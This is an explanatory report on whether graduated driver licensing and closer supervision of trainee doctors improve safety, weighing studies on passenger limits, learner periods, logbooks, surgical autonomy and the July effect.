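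A restriction can sometimes reduce exposure even after it ends. In July 2007, the same month as Queensland's reform, New South Wales introduced much the same rule, limiting first-year drivers under 25 to one young passenger late at night. Before the change, late-night trips with several passengers accounted for 2.8 per cent of first-year drivers' crashes but 18.3 per cent of the deaths in their crashes.

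Moore and Morris (2022), in *Shaping the Habits of Teen Drivers*, linked licence and crash records for about 874,000 drivers. They compared changes in late-night crashes with changes in daytime crashes, which should account for safer cars and other general trends. The passenger limit reduced the crashes it targeted by 57 per cent in the first year of driving. In the second and third years, when the limit no longer applied, these crashes were still 44 and 24 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been.

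This looks like learning, but Moore and Morris found that it was mostly reduced driving. They separated crashes that the young driver caused from crashes that someone else caused. Better driving should mainly reduce the crashes a driver causes, while driving less should also reduce the chance of being hit. Both kinds fell by a similar proportion, in the first year and afterwards. (They chose not to use the two-car method because they thought equal mixing probably did not hold.)

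Moore and Morris think that new drivers got into the habit of not driving late at night with a car full of friends. The law may also have persuaded some of them that such trips were dangerous. Among people who had already driven alone for some months when the limit began, late-night crashes with several passengers fell by only 17 per cent in their second to fourth years. That was about half the fall among those who faced the limit from the start, and it could be due to chance.

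A lower crash rate after a restriction ends is therefore weak evidence of better driving skills, and that includes the small fall in third-year crashes under GDL in California.

The New South Wales limit also took little practice away from new drivers, because it banned a small number of very dangerous trips and left them free to practise on all the others. Moore and Morris found no sign that it delayed the development of driving skills or discouraged young people from getting a licence.

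### When new drivers learn

In many studies, crash rates are very low while a supervisor is in the car, jump when the driver first goes out alone, and then fall, steeply at first. Medical Xpress' *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license* (2018) places the peak in the first three months.

The review *How can we produce safer new drivers?* (Helman, Grayson and Parkes, 2010) cites a study of 40,661 drivers in Nova Scotia, whose crash rate fell by 33 per cent between the first and sixth months of solo driving. It fell by 27 per cent even among beginners aged 20 and over. Growing up cannot explain much of this, since few people mature that much in five months.

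New drivers crash less per mile as they cover more miles, so their crashes don't fall only because they drive less once the novelty wears off. In an American study, 911 high school students reported their crashes and mileage. They had 3.2 crashes per 10,000 miles in their first 250 miles, and the rate fell to 1.8 by 500 miles, 1.3 by 750 and about 0.7 by 1,000. If each figure applies to a block of 250 miles, students averaged 0.175 crashes each in their first 1,000 miles, and almost half of those crashes happened in the first 250.

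New drivers probably learn, in part, to notice danger earlier. Helman and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how much people sweated while watching videos of developing road hazards. Novices with 1,000 miles of solo driving began to react much like drivers with at least three years' experience.

Researchers found a similar fall in Great Britain, which had no GDL. The curve therefore shows that people learn by driving solo, but not that the stages teach them. If the supervised stage taught them, drivers with more supervised experience should start solo driving with a lower crash rate. Helman and colleagues conclude that experience before the licence does not seem to affect crash risk afterwards. More recently, the National Academies' *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure* (2025) found fewer crashes among teenagers who had practised more, according to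 a summary by GHSA, the association of American state highway safety offices. Those teenagers may also have had more careful parents, which could explain some of the difference.

This curve helps explain why a restricted solo stage makes sense. In New South Wales, before the passenger limit existed, the crash rate halved between the first and fourth quarters of the first year of driving alone. Drivers would improve without the limit, but restricting the most dangerous trips lets them improve with less risk. Delaying solo driving protects them for longer but also postpones the experience that seems to teach them most.

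Not all new drivers improve. *Learning to Drive Safely* (Simons-Morton and Ehsani, 2016) describes a study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of 42 newly licensed teenagers for 18 months. About a third had few or no crashes and near-crashes throughout. Another third had many at first but improved rapidly after about six months. The rest had many and did not improve.

KALW, an American public radio station, reported on what appears to be the same study. The teenagers had 37 crashes and 242 near-crashes, while their parents had 2 crashes and 32 near-crashes in the same cars. The teenagers' crash rate fell over time, but their handling of the car improved much less. The proportions are rough because there were only 42 drivers, but there were clearly large differences between people that the average curve doesn't show.

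### New drivers in Ohio

Ohio requires only applicants under 18 to go through the stages, so researchers can compare them with beginners who did not have to. These younger applicants must hold a learner's permit for six months, attend 24 hours of classes, take 8 hours of professional driving lessons and practise for another 50 hours. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* followed 136,643 people aged 16 to 24 who took their first road test in 2018.

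| Age | Failed first road test | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, first 2 months | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, first 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21.6% | 26.0 | 129.7 |
| 17 | 30.9% | 32.5 | 158.3 |
| 18 | 37.5% | 40.6 | 179.9 |
| 19 to 20 | 44.2% | 31.4 | 156.2 |
| 21 to 24 | 43.5% | 27.2 | 130.5 |

Younger beginners usually crash more, but here those who started at 16 had 28 per cent fewer crashes in their first year than those who started at 18. The 16-year-olds did about as well as people who started at 21 to 24, despite being at least five years younger.

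Some of this is probably skill. The 16-year-olds did better on the road test, and restrictions on their later driving could not have affected that. They also had about 7 fewer crashes per 1,000 drivers a month than the 18-year-olds in the first two months, but only 3 to 4 fewer over the rest of the year. We would expect this if training gave them a head start and the 18-year-olds then narrowed the gap through experience.

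But the groups differ in other ways. Ohio's courses and fees cost roughly $400 to $550, so young people with less money have a reason to wait until 18. New drivers in the poorest and least educated tenth of neighbourhoods had 176.1 crashes per 1,000 in the first year, compared with 98.4 in the richest and most educated tenth. Adjusting for neighbourhood reduced the 16-year-olds' advantage from 28 to 23 per cent. The researchers had no data on individual families' incomes, so the adjustment may be too small.

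They then adjusted for time with a learner's permit, failed tests and the final test score, which reduced the advantage to 19 per cent. This second adjustment may remove some of the intended benefit, because a longer learner period and better driving are among the stages' aims.

The study also had no data on mileage. The 16-year-olds still faced GDL restrictions after they passed, so they may have crashed less because they drove less, or at safer times. Only 0.8 per cent of those who applied at 18 or older had taken the training, so the researchers could not compare trained and untrained beginners of the same age.

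Results from other states are less favourable to younger beginners. Foss and colleagues found that, under GDL in California and North Carolina, people who started at 16, 17 and 18 were about equally likely to crash in their first several months of driving alone. Those who started at 18 then improved faster. Ohio's results may differ because its training is better, or because its 18-year-old beginners differ more from its 16-year-olds. The Ohio results make a learning effect plausible, but they don't outweigh the evidence that GDL works mainly by reducing driving.

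### How a supervisor can hide a learner's weaknesses

The jump in crashes at the start of solo driving can occur without drivers getting worse, because until then a supervisor shared the work. Simons-Morton and Ehsani call this co-driving. A parent tells the learner when to change lanes, points out a pedestrian, says to slow down before a bend and forbids phone calls. In recordings of practice drives, much of what parents say about driving is of this kind. They less often explain a general rule the learner could use later, such as driving slowly near houses because children may run out.

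Supervision can hide large differences between learners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over 100 trips alone one learner would make 20 mistakes serious enough to cause a crash and another would make 4. If a supervising parent caught 95 per cent of these mistakes, the first learner would have an average of 1 uncaught mistake and the second 0.2. Either could finish 100 supervised trips without a crash, even though the first is five times as dangerous alone.

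Supervision hides some weaknesses more than others. A parent can easily see whether a learner steers smoothly or stays in lane, basic skills that most people pick up after about six hours of instruction. It is much harder to see whether the learner would notice a hazard without a warning, ignore a phone or resist showing off to friends. Simons-Morton and Ehsani point out that no responsible supervisor would let a learner's attention drift just to see what happened.

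These weaknesses can last well beyond the learner stage. In a test-track experiment, newly licensed teenagers were more likely than experienced adults to run a red light while using a phone. They were no better at stopping after a year of driving alone, by which time they had driven an average of 3,000 miles.

Supervisors can better judge a learner's skill by giving fewer instructions and choosing harder roads as the learner improves. Simons-Morton and Ehsani recommend making the later stages of practice as much like solo driving as possible. Crash rates are still a poor measure of progress, because a good supervisor prevents most crashes whatever the learner's skill. In Nova Scotia, learners' crash rate was very low and did not change over two years of supervised driving, so we can't tell from it how much they improved.

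## What lets a new driver advance, and do those conditions predict safety?

Most new drivers advance by waiting, logging practice hours, passing tests or keeping a clean record. The evidence supports a longer wait most consistently and is mixed on practice hours. It is less clear how well tests and clean records identify safe drivers.

Only a condition meant to screen drivers needs to predict how safely they will drive later. A long waiting period, for example, can reduce crashes without showing who is ready.

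### Minimum time as a learner

The licensing authority knows when each learner got a permit and won't test anyone until a minimum period has passed. According to the Department for Transport's consultation paper for Great Britain, *Introducing a minimum learning period for learner drivers (category B driving licence)* (2026), minimum periods in Australasia and North America range from 3 to 12 months. Victoria, Australia, requires 12 months for learners under 21, 6 months for those aged 21 to 24 and 3 months for anyone older.

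A permit's issue date is hard to fake, but a learner can wait out the required period without driving. Someone who leaves the permit unused for 11 months and then takes a few lessons meets the requirement as much as someone who drove every week.

Even so, longer waits seem to help. *The effectiveness of mandating supervised driving practice requirements on improving road safety* (Koppel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published between 2003 and 2024. The studies consistently linked longer permit periods to fewer crashes and traffic offences in the early months of independent driving. The review covered only outcomes after licensing, so the benefit is not just that learners rarely crash while they wait. But people who wait longer are also older when they first drive alone, which could account for some of the benefit. The review describes the studies' results without combining them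 into one estimate.

The Department for Transport lists six evaluations of minimum learner periods introduced without new restrictions on solo driving. Four found 5 to 33 per cent fewer collisions. They covered 12-month periods in Ontario and Quebec and 6-month periods in Kentucky and Connecticut. The other two, in California and the city of San Diego, found no effect from six months and 50 hours of practice.

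Some of these places changed other rules too. Kentucky required 60 hours of practice, Connecticut added two hours of professional instruction, and Quebec banned new drivers from drinking any alcohol before driving. The department took the two Californian results from a review and could not tell whether they measured the effect of the learner period or of the whole GDL system.

The department also cites Ehsani, Bingham and Shope (2013), who studied American states that introduced minimum learner periods or practice hours between 1990 and 2009. Minimum periods reduced fatal collisions per head among 16- and 17-year-olds by 7 per cent overall, but minimum hours had no significant effect. The 7 per cent reduction is weaker evidence of better driving than Koppel and colleagues' result because it is measured per head, not per driver.

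### Time off for taking a course

Ontario requires new drivers to spend 12 months as learners, but a "time discount" reduces this to 8 months for those who complete an education course.

The course would have to be very effective to make up for the lost months of supervision. In the first year after getting a permit, someone who takes the course can drive alone for four months, while someone who doesn't must stay supervised throughout. Supervised learners hardly ever crash, so those who take the course will probably have more crashes that year even if it makes them somewhat better drivers.

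Some Australian states instead reduce the required practice hours for learners who take lessons or a course. Queensland normally requires 100 hours from learners under 25, but 80 are enough for someone who spends 10 of them with a professional instructor. In New South Wales, a five-hour course counts as 20 of the required 120 hours.

Some evidence suggests that professional lessons help. *Review of Queensland's Learner Driver Program* (Newstead, Gao and Rampollard, 2025), a Monash University evaluation, found that learners who had used an instructor had 23 per cent lower odds of a crash in their first six months of solo driving (95 per cent confidence interval, 9 to 35 per cent). The difference was smaller after that. Families who pay for lessons may differ in other ways, such as having safer cars, and the study had no data on income or vehicles. It also found no clear link between crashes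 and the share of practice hours spent with an instructor. The result supports some professional teaching but does not show that one hour of it can replace three hours with a parent.

### Logged practice hours

An hours requirement addresses the main weakness of a waiting period because the learner has to drive. The Department for Transport cites a 2011 study of Queensland in which learners practised over 29 hours more on average after the state introduced a logbook.

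A logbook of practice hours is easier to falsify than an officially recorded date. Queensland's electronic logbook, which replaced paper in May 2016, had no check for inflated or backdated entries. Newstead and colleagues found single drives of implausible length, odometer readings above 999,999 and practice dated after the learner had started driving alone. They excluded about 5 per cent of the records for such faults, but their checks would not have caught an invented entry with a plausible time and length. Other studies report that most learners comply, according to the Department for Transport, but these relied on self-reports from unrepresentative groups or on small samples, one of which covered only 41 logbooks.

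The requirement also makes its own effect hard to study. Most Queensland learners stopped after recording just over 100 hours, leaving few people with 60 or 160 hours to compare. Among those with usable records, drivers who logged more hours did not have fewer crashes, and they had slightly more in the second six months of solo driving. Less confident learners may practise for longer, which would make practice look harmful when it is not.

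Newstead and colleagues found a much stronger pattern when they compared states. The table shows how often provisional drivers, who drive alone under restrictions, crashed compared with fully licensed drivers in the same state.

| State | Required hours | Fatal crashes | All injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | 50 | 7.2 times | 4.4 times |
| Queensland | 100 | 3.2 times | 2.9 times |
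| New South Wales | 120 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Victoria | 120 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |

The comparison has a serious flaw that weakens its support for more practice. The researchers had reliable data on the licence types of drivers in crashes only for Queensland. For the other three states, they used the drivers' ages and Queensland's pattern of licences by age to estimate how many had provisional licences. They then divided these estimates by each state's actual number of provisional licences. A state that keeps drivers on provisional licences for longer has more such licences, so its crash rate would look lower even if its drivers were no safer. The states also differ in other rules, such as Victoria's minimum age of 18 for driving alone.

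Koppel and colleagues are more cautious. They conclude that drivers with more supervised experience tended to drive more safely, but that the evidence for any particular number of hours was mixed. Gilpin's finding that deaths rose under compulsory practice hours is one reason for caution.

### The road test

In a road test, an examiner can fail learners who are clearly unready to drive. Queensland's test assesses driving skill, decision-making, awareness of the road and how the learner shares it with others. But the drive is short and the learner knows someone is watching, so the examiner can't tell whether the learner would answer a phone when driving alone.

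Test results predict later safety somewhat, since each failed attempt in Ohio was associated with more crashes after licensing. But this is a difference between groups, and many people who fail once go on to drive safely.

More practice may help people pass, but the evidence is weak. The pass rate in New South Wales rose by 5 percentage points after the state raised required practice from 50 to 120 hours, even though it made the test harder at the same time. The study did not test whether the rise could be due to chance. In Queensland, the pass rate was 7 per cent higher after the state introduced its 100-hour rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

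A test can screen drivers only if failing to pass it eventually has a consequence. Learners who are allowed retakes can keep trying until they have a good day, and some may be able to avoid the test altogether. The Irish Times' *Loophole enabling drivers to stay on roads without taking test finally closed* (2026) reported that 73,000 people in Ireland were on their third or later learner permit. About 35,000 of them had booked and paid for a test before new rules took effect. *Laws around learner drivers will get tighter this weekend* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that learners who have not passed within seven years now have to start the whole process again.

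### Hazard tests and the Queensland reforms

A hazard perception test measures whether a driver notices danger in time, which is hard to judge from the passenger seat. Queensland's online version has 25 computer-generated videos and takes 15 to 30 minutes. Learners can take it after six months and must pass it before the road test. They could learn to do well on the videos without driving any better, and taking the test online makes it easier to get help from someone in the room.

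The Department for Transport cites *Cohort II*, a 2008 British study of new drivers, which found that training can improve hazard perception and that better perception can reduce collisions. That finding does not show how well passing Queensland's hazard perception test predicts safety, and the Monash researchers had no record of how many times each person took the test.

Until June 2021, Queensland gave the test partway through the solo stage, between two licences called P1 and P2. The state then revised the test and moved it to before P1. This was the last of four reforms that Newstead and colleagues evaluated using licence records and police reports of injury crashes. The others were the electronic logbook, an online course for learners called PrepL, and an online guide for their supervisors.

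The table shows how new drivers' odds of a crash changed relative to those of drivers in their early thirties. Each row compares one period with the years before the first reform, so later rows include the effects of earlier reforms.

| Latest reform | First 6 months of P1 | Second 6 months of P1 | First year of P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic logbook, May 2016 | −13% | −12% | −2% |
| PrepL course, November 2018 | +21% | +13% | +12% |
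| Supervisors' guide, October 2019 | −1% | −5% | −9% |
| Earlier hazard test, June 2021 | +9% | −40% | −35% |

The logbook's 13 per cent reduction could plausibly be due to chance. It was barely statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 25 per cent, and it disappeared in the next period, although learners were still using the logbook.

The large falls after the hazard test moved are also hard to interpret. A test that screens out unready learners should help most in the first months of driving alone, but there was no fall then. The test moved during the COVID-19 pandemic, which affected how much people drove and when they got their licences. The licence records also seem to have missed some drivers in their second six months of P1 between October 2021 and August 2023.

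PrepL looks better when individuals are compared. Learners can either take the course, which ends with a test requiring 90 per cent correct answers, or sit a written road rules test. Those who completed PrepL had 25 per cent lower odds of a crash in their first year as learners. In their first six months, the odds were 14 per cent lower, but the interval ran from 28 per cent lower to 4 per cent higher. People who choose a long course over a written test may also already be more careful. The report counts PrepL and the logbook as the most beneficial reforms, but the evidence on crashes is weaker than that suggests.

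Newstead, Oxley and colleagues (2025), in the summary volume of the same review, propose organising the learner programme around eight competencies. This would shift attention from how long learners have practised to what they can do. Each competency would still need a reliable test.

### Are drivers really most dangerous in a later stage?

The evaluation also reported that crash rates, unexpectedly, appeared to be highest in the first year of P2, when drivers have fewer restrictions. Rates had fallen earlier, between the first and second halves of the first P1 year, as we would expect from drivers gaining experience. Recorded traffic offences were also highest in the first year of P2. Newstead and colleagues call for urgent investigation and suggest heavier penalties for P2 drivers.

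P2 drivers may drive more, or at more dangerous times, once the restrictions ease. The study had no data on distances driven, so it could not test this.

However, the study's statistical models do not clearly show a rise. Compared with drivers in their early thirties, new drivers' odds of a crash were 1.83 times as high in the first half of P1, 1.88 times in the second half and 1.76 times in the first year of P2. These ratios exclude the estimated effect of age. If the new drivers were about 13 years younger than the comparison drivers, including that effect raises the ratios to roughly 3.6, 3.2 and 2.3. This suggests that risk fell from stage to stage, although the comparison is rough because each stage has a slightly different comparison group.

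The length of follow-up might explain the conflict, since the researchers followed drivers for six months in each half of P1 but for a year in P2. If the plotted figures are the share of drivers who crashed during follow-up, P2 would look worst because it covers twice as much time. The report describes the figures as annual, so this may not be the reason. Either way, the conflict makes the high P2 risk doubtful evidence that drivers move to P2 too soon.

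### Clean records and losing a licence

Some systems require drivers to keep a clean record before they can advance, and many take permissions away after a violation. Great Britain has no graduated stages after the driving test, but it does demote drivers. As in Northern Ireland, new drivers who reach six penalty points within two years lose their licence, and points from the learner stage count. To drive alone again, they must get a provisional licence and pass the theory and practical tests. A court must ban anyone convicted of dangerous driving until they pass a longer, more demanding test.

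A rule like this could reduce crashes by removing dangerous drivers from the road or by making others more careful. The Queensland evaluation tested neither effect, so its suggestion of heavier penalties for P2 drivers is a proposal rather than a finding. The evaluation also did not examine whether drivers with offences were more likely to crash.

A clean record is also weak evidence of safe driving, because serious mistakes are rare and police miss many offences. If new drivers crashed twice as often as Ohio's 16-year-olds, at about 260 crashes per 1,000 drivers a year, more than three-quarters would probably still have no crash in their first year. Someone who hardly drives will also usually have a clean record.

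Recorded offences depend partly on where the police are. In Queensland's small rural towns, drivers in their first year of P2 had 47 per cent higher odds of a crash that killed or hospitalised someone than those in cities, but the same odds of having a recorded offence. Serious offences were more common in the towns, so they may be a better warning sign than the total number of offences.

Whether drivers appear to have improved can depend on which offences are counted. After PrepL began, P2 drivers' odds of having any offence were 13 per cent lower than before the reforms, relative to older drivers, but their odds of a serious offence were 27 per cent higher. The researchers could not explain the difference.

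### Great Britain's proposed minimum learning period

Learners in Great Britain can currently book a practical test as soon as they pass the theory test. In January 2026, the Department for Transport opened a consultation on changing this. Drivers aged 17 to 24 held 6 per cent of licences in 2024 but were involved in 24 per cent of fatal and serious collisions.

The consultation paper has no preferred option, but a bulletin about it, *Reminder*, describes a minimum period of three or six months. The period would run from the day the learner passes the theory test, whether or not they drive during it, and even a year of practice before the test would not count. The department also asked about compulsory practice hours, a logbook, a set syllabus, online learning and exemptions.

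A modest requirement, such as 50 hours of practice, might change little for the typical learner. In several British studies, new drivers reported, on average, 37 to 52 hours with an instructor and 13 to 20 with family or friends, although individuals probably varied widely. A 50-hour minimum would mainly affect those who now practise much less than average.

The department bases its argument for compulsory measures partly on Driver2020, a trial of five voluntary measures that did not detectably reduce collisions in the first year of driving. Only 3 per cent of the people offered the trial's logbook app used it. If the app had cut those users' collisions by 20 per cent, collisions among everyone offered it would have fallen by only 0.6 per cent. The trial therefore shows that few people will use a logbook voluntarily, but not whether a compulsory one would make drivers safer.

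The department also asked whether drivers who lose their licence at six points should have to complete any new minimum period before retaking the test. They can currently regain their licence as soon as they pass both tests, so a six-month minimum would make the penalty considerably heavier.

The consultation closed on 11 May 2026. Total Drive, a company that serves driving instructors, reported afterwards that the government was reviewing the responses. The government did not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026.

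## Does closer supervision of trainee doctors protect patients?

Closer supervision probably protects some patients, but it is hard to show how many. Two randomised trials added senior doctors in settings where residents could already call on one, and neither found a clear benefit. Studies of surgery suggest that residents can safely do the operations senior surgeons choose to leave to them, but this may not hold for other operations.

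In American hospitals, the senior doctor responsible for a patient's care is the attending physician. The British equivalent is a consultant.

### Senior doctors on the morning round

Residents on a hospital ward visit their patients each morning to plan the day's treatment. In *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety, and Resident Education*, Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018) tested whether patients are safer when an attending physician joins these rounds. The nine-month trial covered 1,259 patients in a large teaching hospital. Each of 22 attendings worked both ways, in random order, either joining the rounds for patients who were already in hospital or staying away but remaining available.

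There were 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days when attendings joined the rounds and 107.6 when they did not. The 15 per cent difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.21). A rough calculation from the two confidence intervals suggests that the effect of joining the rounds could range from preventing about 40 errors per 1,000 patient-days to adding about 10, so the trial doesn't rule out a substantial benefit. Finn told Physician's Weekly that deaths, transfers to intensive care and length of stay did not differ significantly either.

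The effect on the residents was clearer. Rounds took the same amount of time, but interns (first-year residents) spoke for 55 minutes when an attending was present, instead of 64. With an attending present, 72 per cent of interns felt autonomous, compared with 91 per cent without one. Among more senior residents, the figures were 58 and 97 per cent. Attendings rated the quality of care higher when they took part.

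Ciarkowski, a hospital doctor who summarised the trial for colleagues, points out that it took place at a single centre that emphasises resident autonomy. Residents there may have been better prepared than most to manage without an attending.

### A specialist in intensive care at night

Many hospitals have begun to keep an intensivist, a senior specialist in intensive care, in the unit overnight. In *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013) tested this for a year at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. In randomly chosen weeks, an intensivist worked in the unit from 7 pm to 7 am alongside the usual three residents. In the other weeks, the residents could telephone an intensivist at home.

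The trial included 1,598 patients, many of them extremely ill. Of the patients who had an intensivist present on their first night, 19 per cent died in the intensive care unit, compared with 18 per cent of those who did not. The relative risk of death was 1.07, with a confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.28, so the trial is consistent with anything from 10 per cent fewer deaths to 28 per cent more. Length of stay, the main outcome, did not differ significantly.

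Residents still had substantial supervision on nights without an intensivist on site. The hospital expected them to discuss every new admission and critical event with a senior colleague within an hour, in person or by telephone. Intensivists at home and fellows (doctors in more advanced training) each received a median of two calls a night. Intensivists also ran the unit during the day.

An observational study that Kerlin and colleagues cite suggests that the effect of having an intensivist at night depends on daytime staffing. Night-time intensivists were associated with lower mortality in 22 American units where intensivists did not routinely treat patients by day, but not in 27 units where they did. This fits the idea that the first layer of expert supervision helps more than the next, although the two groups of hospitals may have differed in other ways.

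Unlike Finn's residents, most residents who answered a survey in the Pennsylvania trial felt the extra supervisor left them enough autonomy and improved their education. Only 45 per cent responded, and Kerlin and colleagues note that they worded the questions positively. Still, a supervisor who is nearby at night may restrict residents less than one who joins the discussion of every patient.

### Operations that senior surgeons leave to residents

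Surgeons scrub before an operation, which means washing thoroughly and putting on a sterile gown and gloves. An attending who has not scrubbed can watch and advise but cannot immediately take over.

In *Association between operative autonomy of surgical residents and patient outcomes*, Oliver, Kunac and colleagues (2022) used records of 1.3 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. Residents did 138,750 of these without an attending surgeon scrubbed in. The researchers matched nearly all of those operations to similar procedures on similar patients in which a resident worked with a scrubbed attending.

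Across 137,749 pairs, when no attending was scrubbed in, the odds of death within 30 days were 3 per cent higher (confidence interval 3 per cent lower to 11 per cent higher) and complications were slightly less common. Oliver and colleagues conclude that efforts to increase trainees' autonomy are "both safe and needed".

The data don't establish that, because attendings choose which operations to leave to residents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that residents take part in 400 simple operations and 600 difficult ones. The risk of death in a simple operation is 0.5 per cent whether or not the attending scrubs. In a difficult one, it is 2 per cent if the attending scrubs and 3 per cent if not. The attendings leave 200 of the simple operations to residents and scrub for everything else.

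On average, one of the residents' 200 patients would die (0.5 per cent), and 13 of the other 800 (1.6 per cent), so the raw figures make it look dangerous for the attending to scrub. Matching corrects this by comparing simple operations with each other, which rightly shows no difference. But six more patients would die if the attendings also stopped scrubbing for the difficult operations, and the matched comparison contains no information about those patients.

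In *Patient Surgical Outcomes When Surgery Residents Are the Primary Surgeon*, Kashner, Greenberg and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate what would have happened to patients whose attending scrubbed if the attending had not. They used the same VA database, limited to 862,425 non-emergency operations in which a resident was the primary surgeon. Attendings scrubbed for 85 per cent of these. The other 15 per cent were too few to match one-to-one, so the researchers used a statistical model to adjust for the patient's health, the procedure, the resident's experience and the hospital.

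Before adjustment, 15 per 1,000 patients died when the attending scrubbed in and 12 per 1,000 when the attending did not. Adjustment reversed the difference. Kashner and colleagues estimate that if the attendings who scrubbed in had not, deaths would have risen from 14.5 to 16.6 per 1,000 patients (confidence interval for the increase, 0.04 to 4.26). They also estimate that there would have been about 6 more patients with complications and 11 more readmissions per 1,000.

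Both VA studies could be right, since one covers operations that attendings left to residents and the other covers operations they joined. But Kashner's result depends heavily on the adjustment. The apparent benefit of a scrubbed attending was largest in chest, vascular and orthopaedic surgery, while in urology more patients died when the attending scrubbed, even after adjustment. Attendings are unlikely to make urological surgery more dangerous, so the adjustment may not account for some of the reasons they scrub for particular patients.

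A smaller VA study of general surgery, described by Kashner and colleagues, also produced different results depending on the method. A comparison of 11,181 matched pairs found no difference in complications, but a regression analysis found more complications when the attending surgeon did not scrub in.

None of these studies compares supervised with unsupervised surgery. Even in the operations that Kashner and colleagues classed as "not scrubbed", the attending was in the operating room in 91 per cent of cases and immediately available elsewhere in the operating suite in the rest.

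### Operations with no consultant in the room

A British study, *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* (Goh, Png and colleagues, 2026), used a stricter definition, counting residents as unsupervised only if no consultant was in the operating theatre. It followed patients aged 60 and over at 77 hospitals for four months after surgery. The hazard ratios in the table adjust for differences between patients, and a ratio below 1 means the unsupervised residents' patients did better.

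| | Consultant in theatre | No consultant in theatre | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,309 | 3,056 | |
| Kidney failure before surgery | 9.3% | 6.1% | |
| Illness that constantly threatens life | 15.8% | 11.1% | |
| Death | 12.9% | 11.5% | 1.01 (0.88 to 1.16) |
| Another operation | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.61 (0.44 to 0.84) |
| Acute kidney injury | 5.0% | 1.8% | 0.42 (0.30 to 0.57) |
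| Chest infection | 11.2% | 6.7% | 0.73 (0.62 to 0.86) |
| Heart attack | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.55 (0.31 to 0.98) |

A consultant's absence seems unlikely to prevent chest infections or kidney injury. The unsupervised residents' patients were healthier before surgery, and the adjustment probably did not remove all of that difference. Goh and colleagues attribute the pattern to appropriate case selection. They conclude that residents can operate independently on suitable cases, but warn that the pattern does not prove all residents can work alone.

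Researchers can also introduce selection bias when they decide which operations to count. *Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes of “Truly Autonomous” Senior Resident-Led with Consultant-Led Cardiac Surgery* covers 803 heart operations that residents completed without a scrubbed consultant. It excludes another 114 in which a consultant scrubbed in partway through, because of complications or to help the operation along. These made up about one in eight of the operations that residents began without a scrubbed consultant, and probably included many of those that went worst. A fair test of letting residents start without a scrubbed consultant would include them.

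### What happens when new residents arrive

Each July, American teaching hospitals lose their most experienced residents and take on new ones. If inexperienced doctors endanger patients despite supervision, deaths should rise that month, a pattern researchers call the July effect.

The American College of Physicians (2011) publicised a review of 39 studies that found higher mortality, longer hospital stays and longer operations around the yearly changeover of trainee doctors. According to PulmCCM's *Beware the Ides of July*, the larger and better-designed studies in the review found 4 to 12 per cent more deaths, while many small ones found no difference.

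A larger review, *Reassessing the July Effect* by Zogg, Metcalfe and colleagues, found almost no July effect. Of the 113 studies it included, 92 reported none. The combined odds ratio for death was 1.01 (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.05). If 3 per cent of patients normally die, the top of that range would mean about 1.5 extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

Combining studies makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct their shared faults. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, warns that most July studies have serious weaknesses, such as poor comparison groups. *Early In-Hospital Mortality following Trainee Doctors' First Day at Work*, a study of the equivalent August changeover in England, notes that most American studies covered only one or a few hospitals and could not detect small differences. It cites a 2005 study by Huckman and Barro, who used data from more hospitals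 and found a small relative increase in deaths at teaching hospitals.

Sample size is still a problem in recent work. *A nationwide retrospective study of the July effect* found an odds ratio for death of 1.10 among patients with bleeding in the upper digestive tract, and concludes that resident turnover does not contribute to deaths. But the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 1.40, so a considerable increase in the odds of death remains possible.

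The average July effect on deaths is probably small or absent, though some groups of patients may be at greater risk. *Impact of Resident Rotations on Critically Ill Patient Outcomes* examined French intensive care units, where residents change twice a year. It found no overall rise in deaths in the month after a changeover, but higher mortality among less severely ill patients. Senior doctors may concentrate on the sickest patients at these times and leave the others to newcomers, but the finding comes from one subgroup and could also be due to chance.

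The July studies test the effect of inexperience rather than supervision. Hospitals may supervise more closely when residents are new, in which case a steady death rate could mean that supervision is working. A review of 470,000 heart procedures found no July effect on deaths, complications or length of stay. According to AONL's *Study debunks 'July effect'*, the researchers noted that heart surgeons work in teams and supervise new residents directly and strictly. But they did not compare hospitals with strict and loose supervision, so this explanation is untested.

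The Pennsylvania trial varied supervision while residents were new. Kerlin and colleagues found that having a night-time intensivist made no more difference to length of stay from July to early September, when residents were inexperienced, than in the rest of the year. But that period lasted only about ten weeks. The relative risk of readmission to intensive care in those weeks was 0.58, with an interval from 0.10 to 3.39, which is too wide to show whether the intensivist reduced or increased readmissions.

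### Reviews of supervision and the missing evidence on EPAs

Farnan and colleagues' systematic review of clinical supervision, as described by Kashner and colleagues, was more favourable than the two trials. It concluded that supervision affects how residents use resources, whether they follow protocols and how often their procedures cause complications. But most of the studies it covered were small, had weak designs or measured supervision poorly.

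*A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* (2012) concluded that the start of the academic year and residents' progress through training offer the most scope for improving patient outcomes. It also found that medical education research rarely measures patient outcomes, and cited an earlier study in which only 0.7 per cent of articles in leading medical education journals used them to measure performance.

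This gap affects entrustable professional activities (EPAs), the defined units of work that supervisors hand over as a trainee becomes ready. None of the trials, surgical studies or reviews described here tested whether adopting EPAs reduces harm. They compare amounts of supervision or levels of experience, whereas EPAs are used to decide how much supervision each trainee needs. *Patient safety during final-year clerkships* reports interviews in which doctors who supervise German medical students discussed problems on the wards and how EPAs might help. Their answers may help in designing a scheme, but they can't show that patients do better under one.

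EPAs might still protect patients if supervisors' judgements identify who is ready, but that depends on whether their ratings predict patient outcomes.

### Why finding no difference proves little

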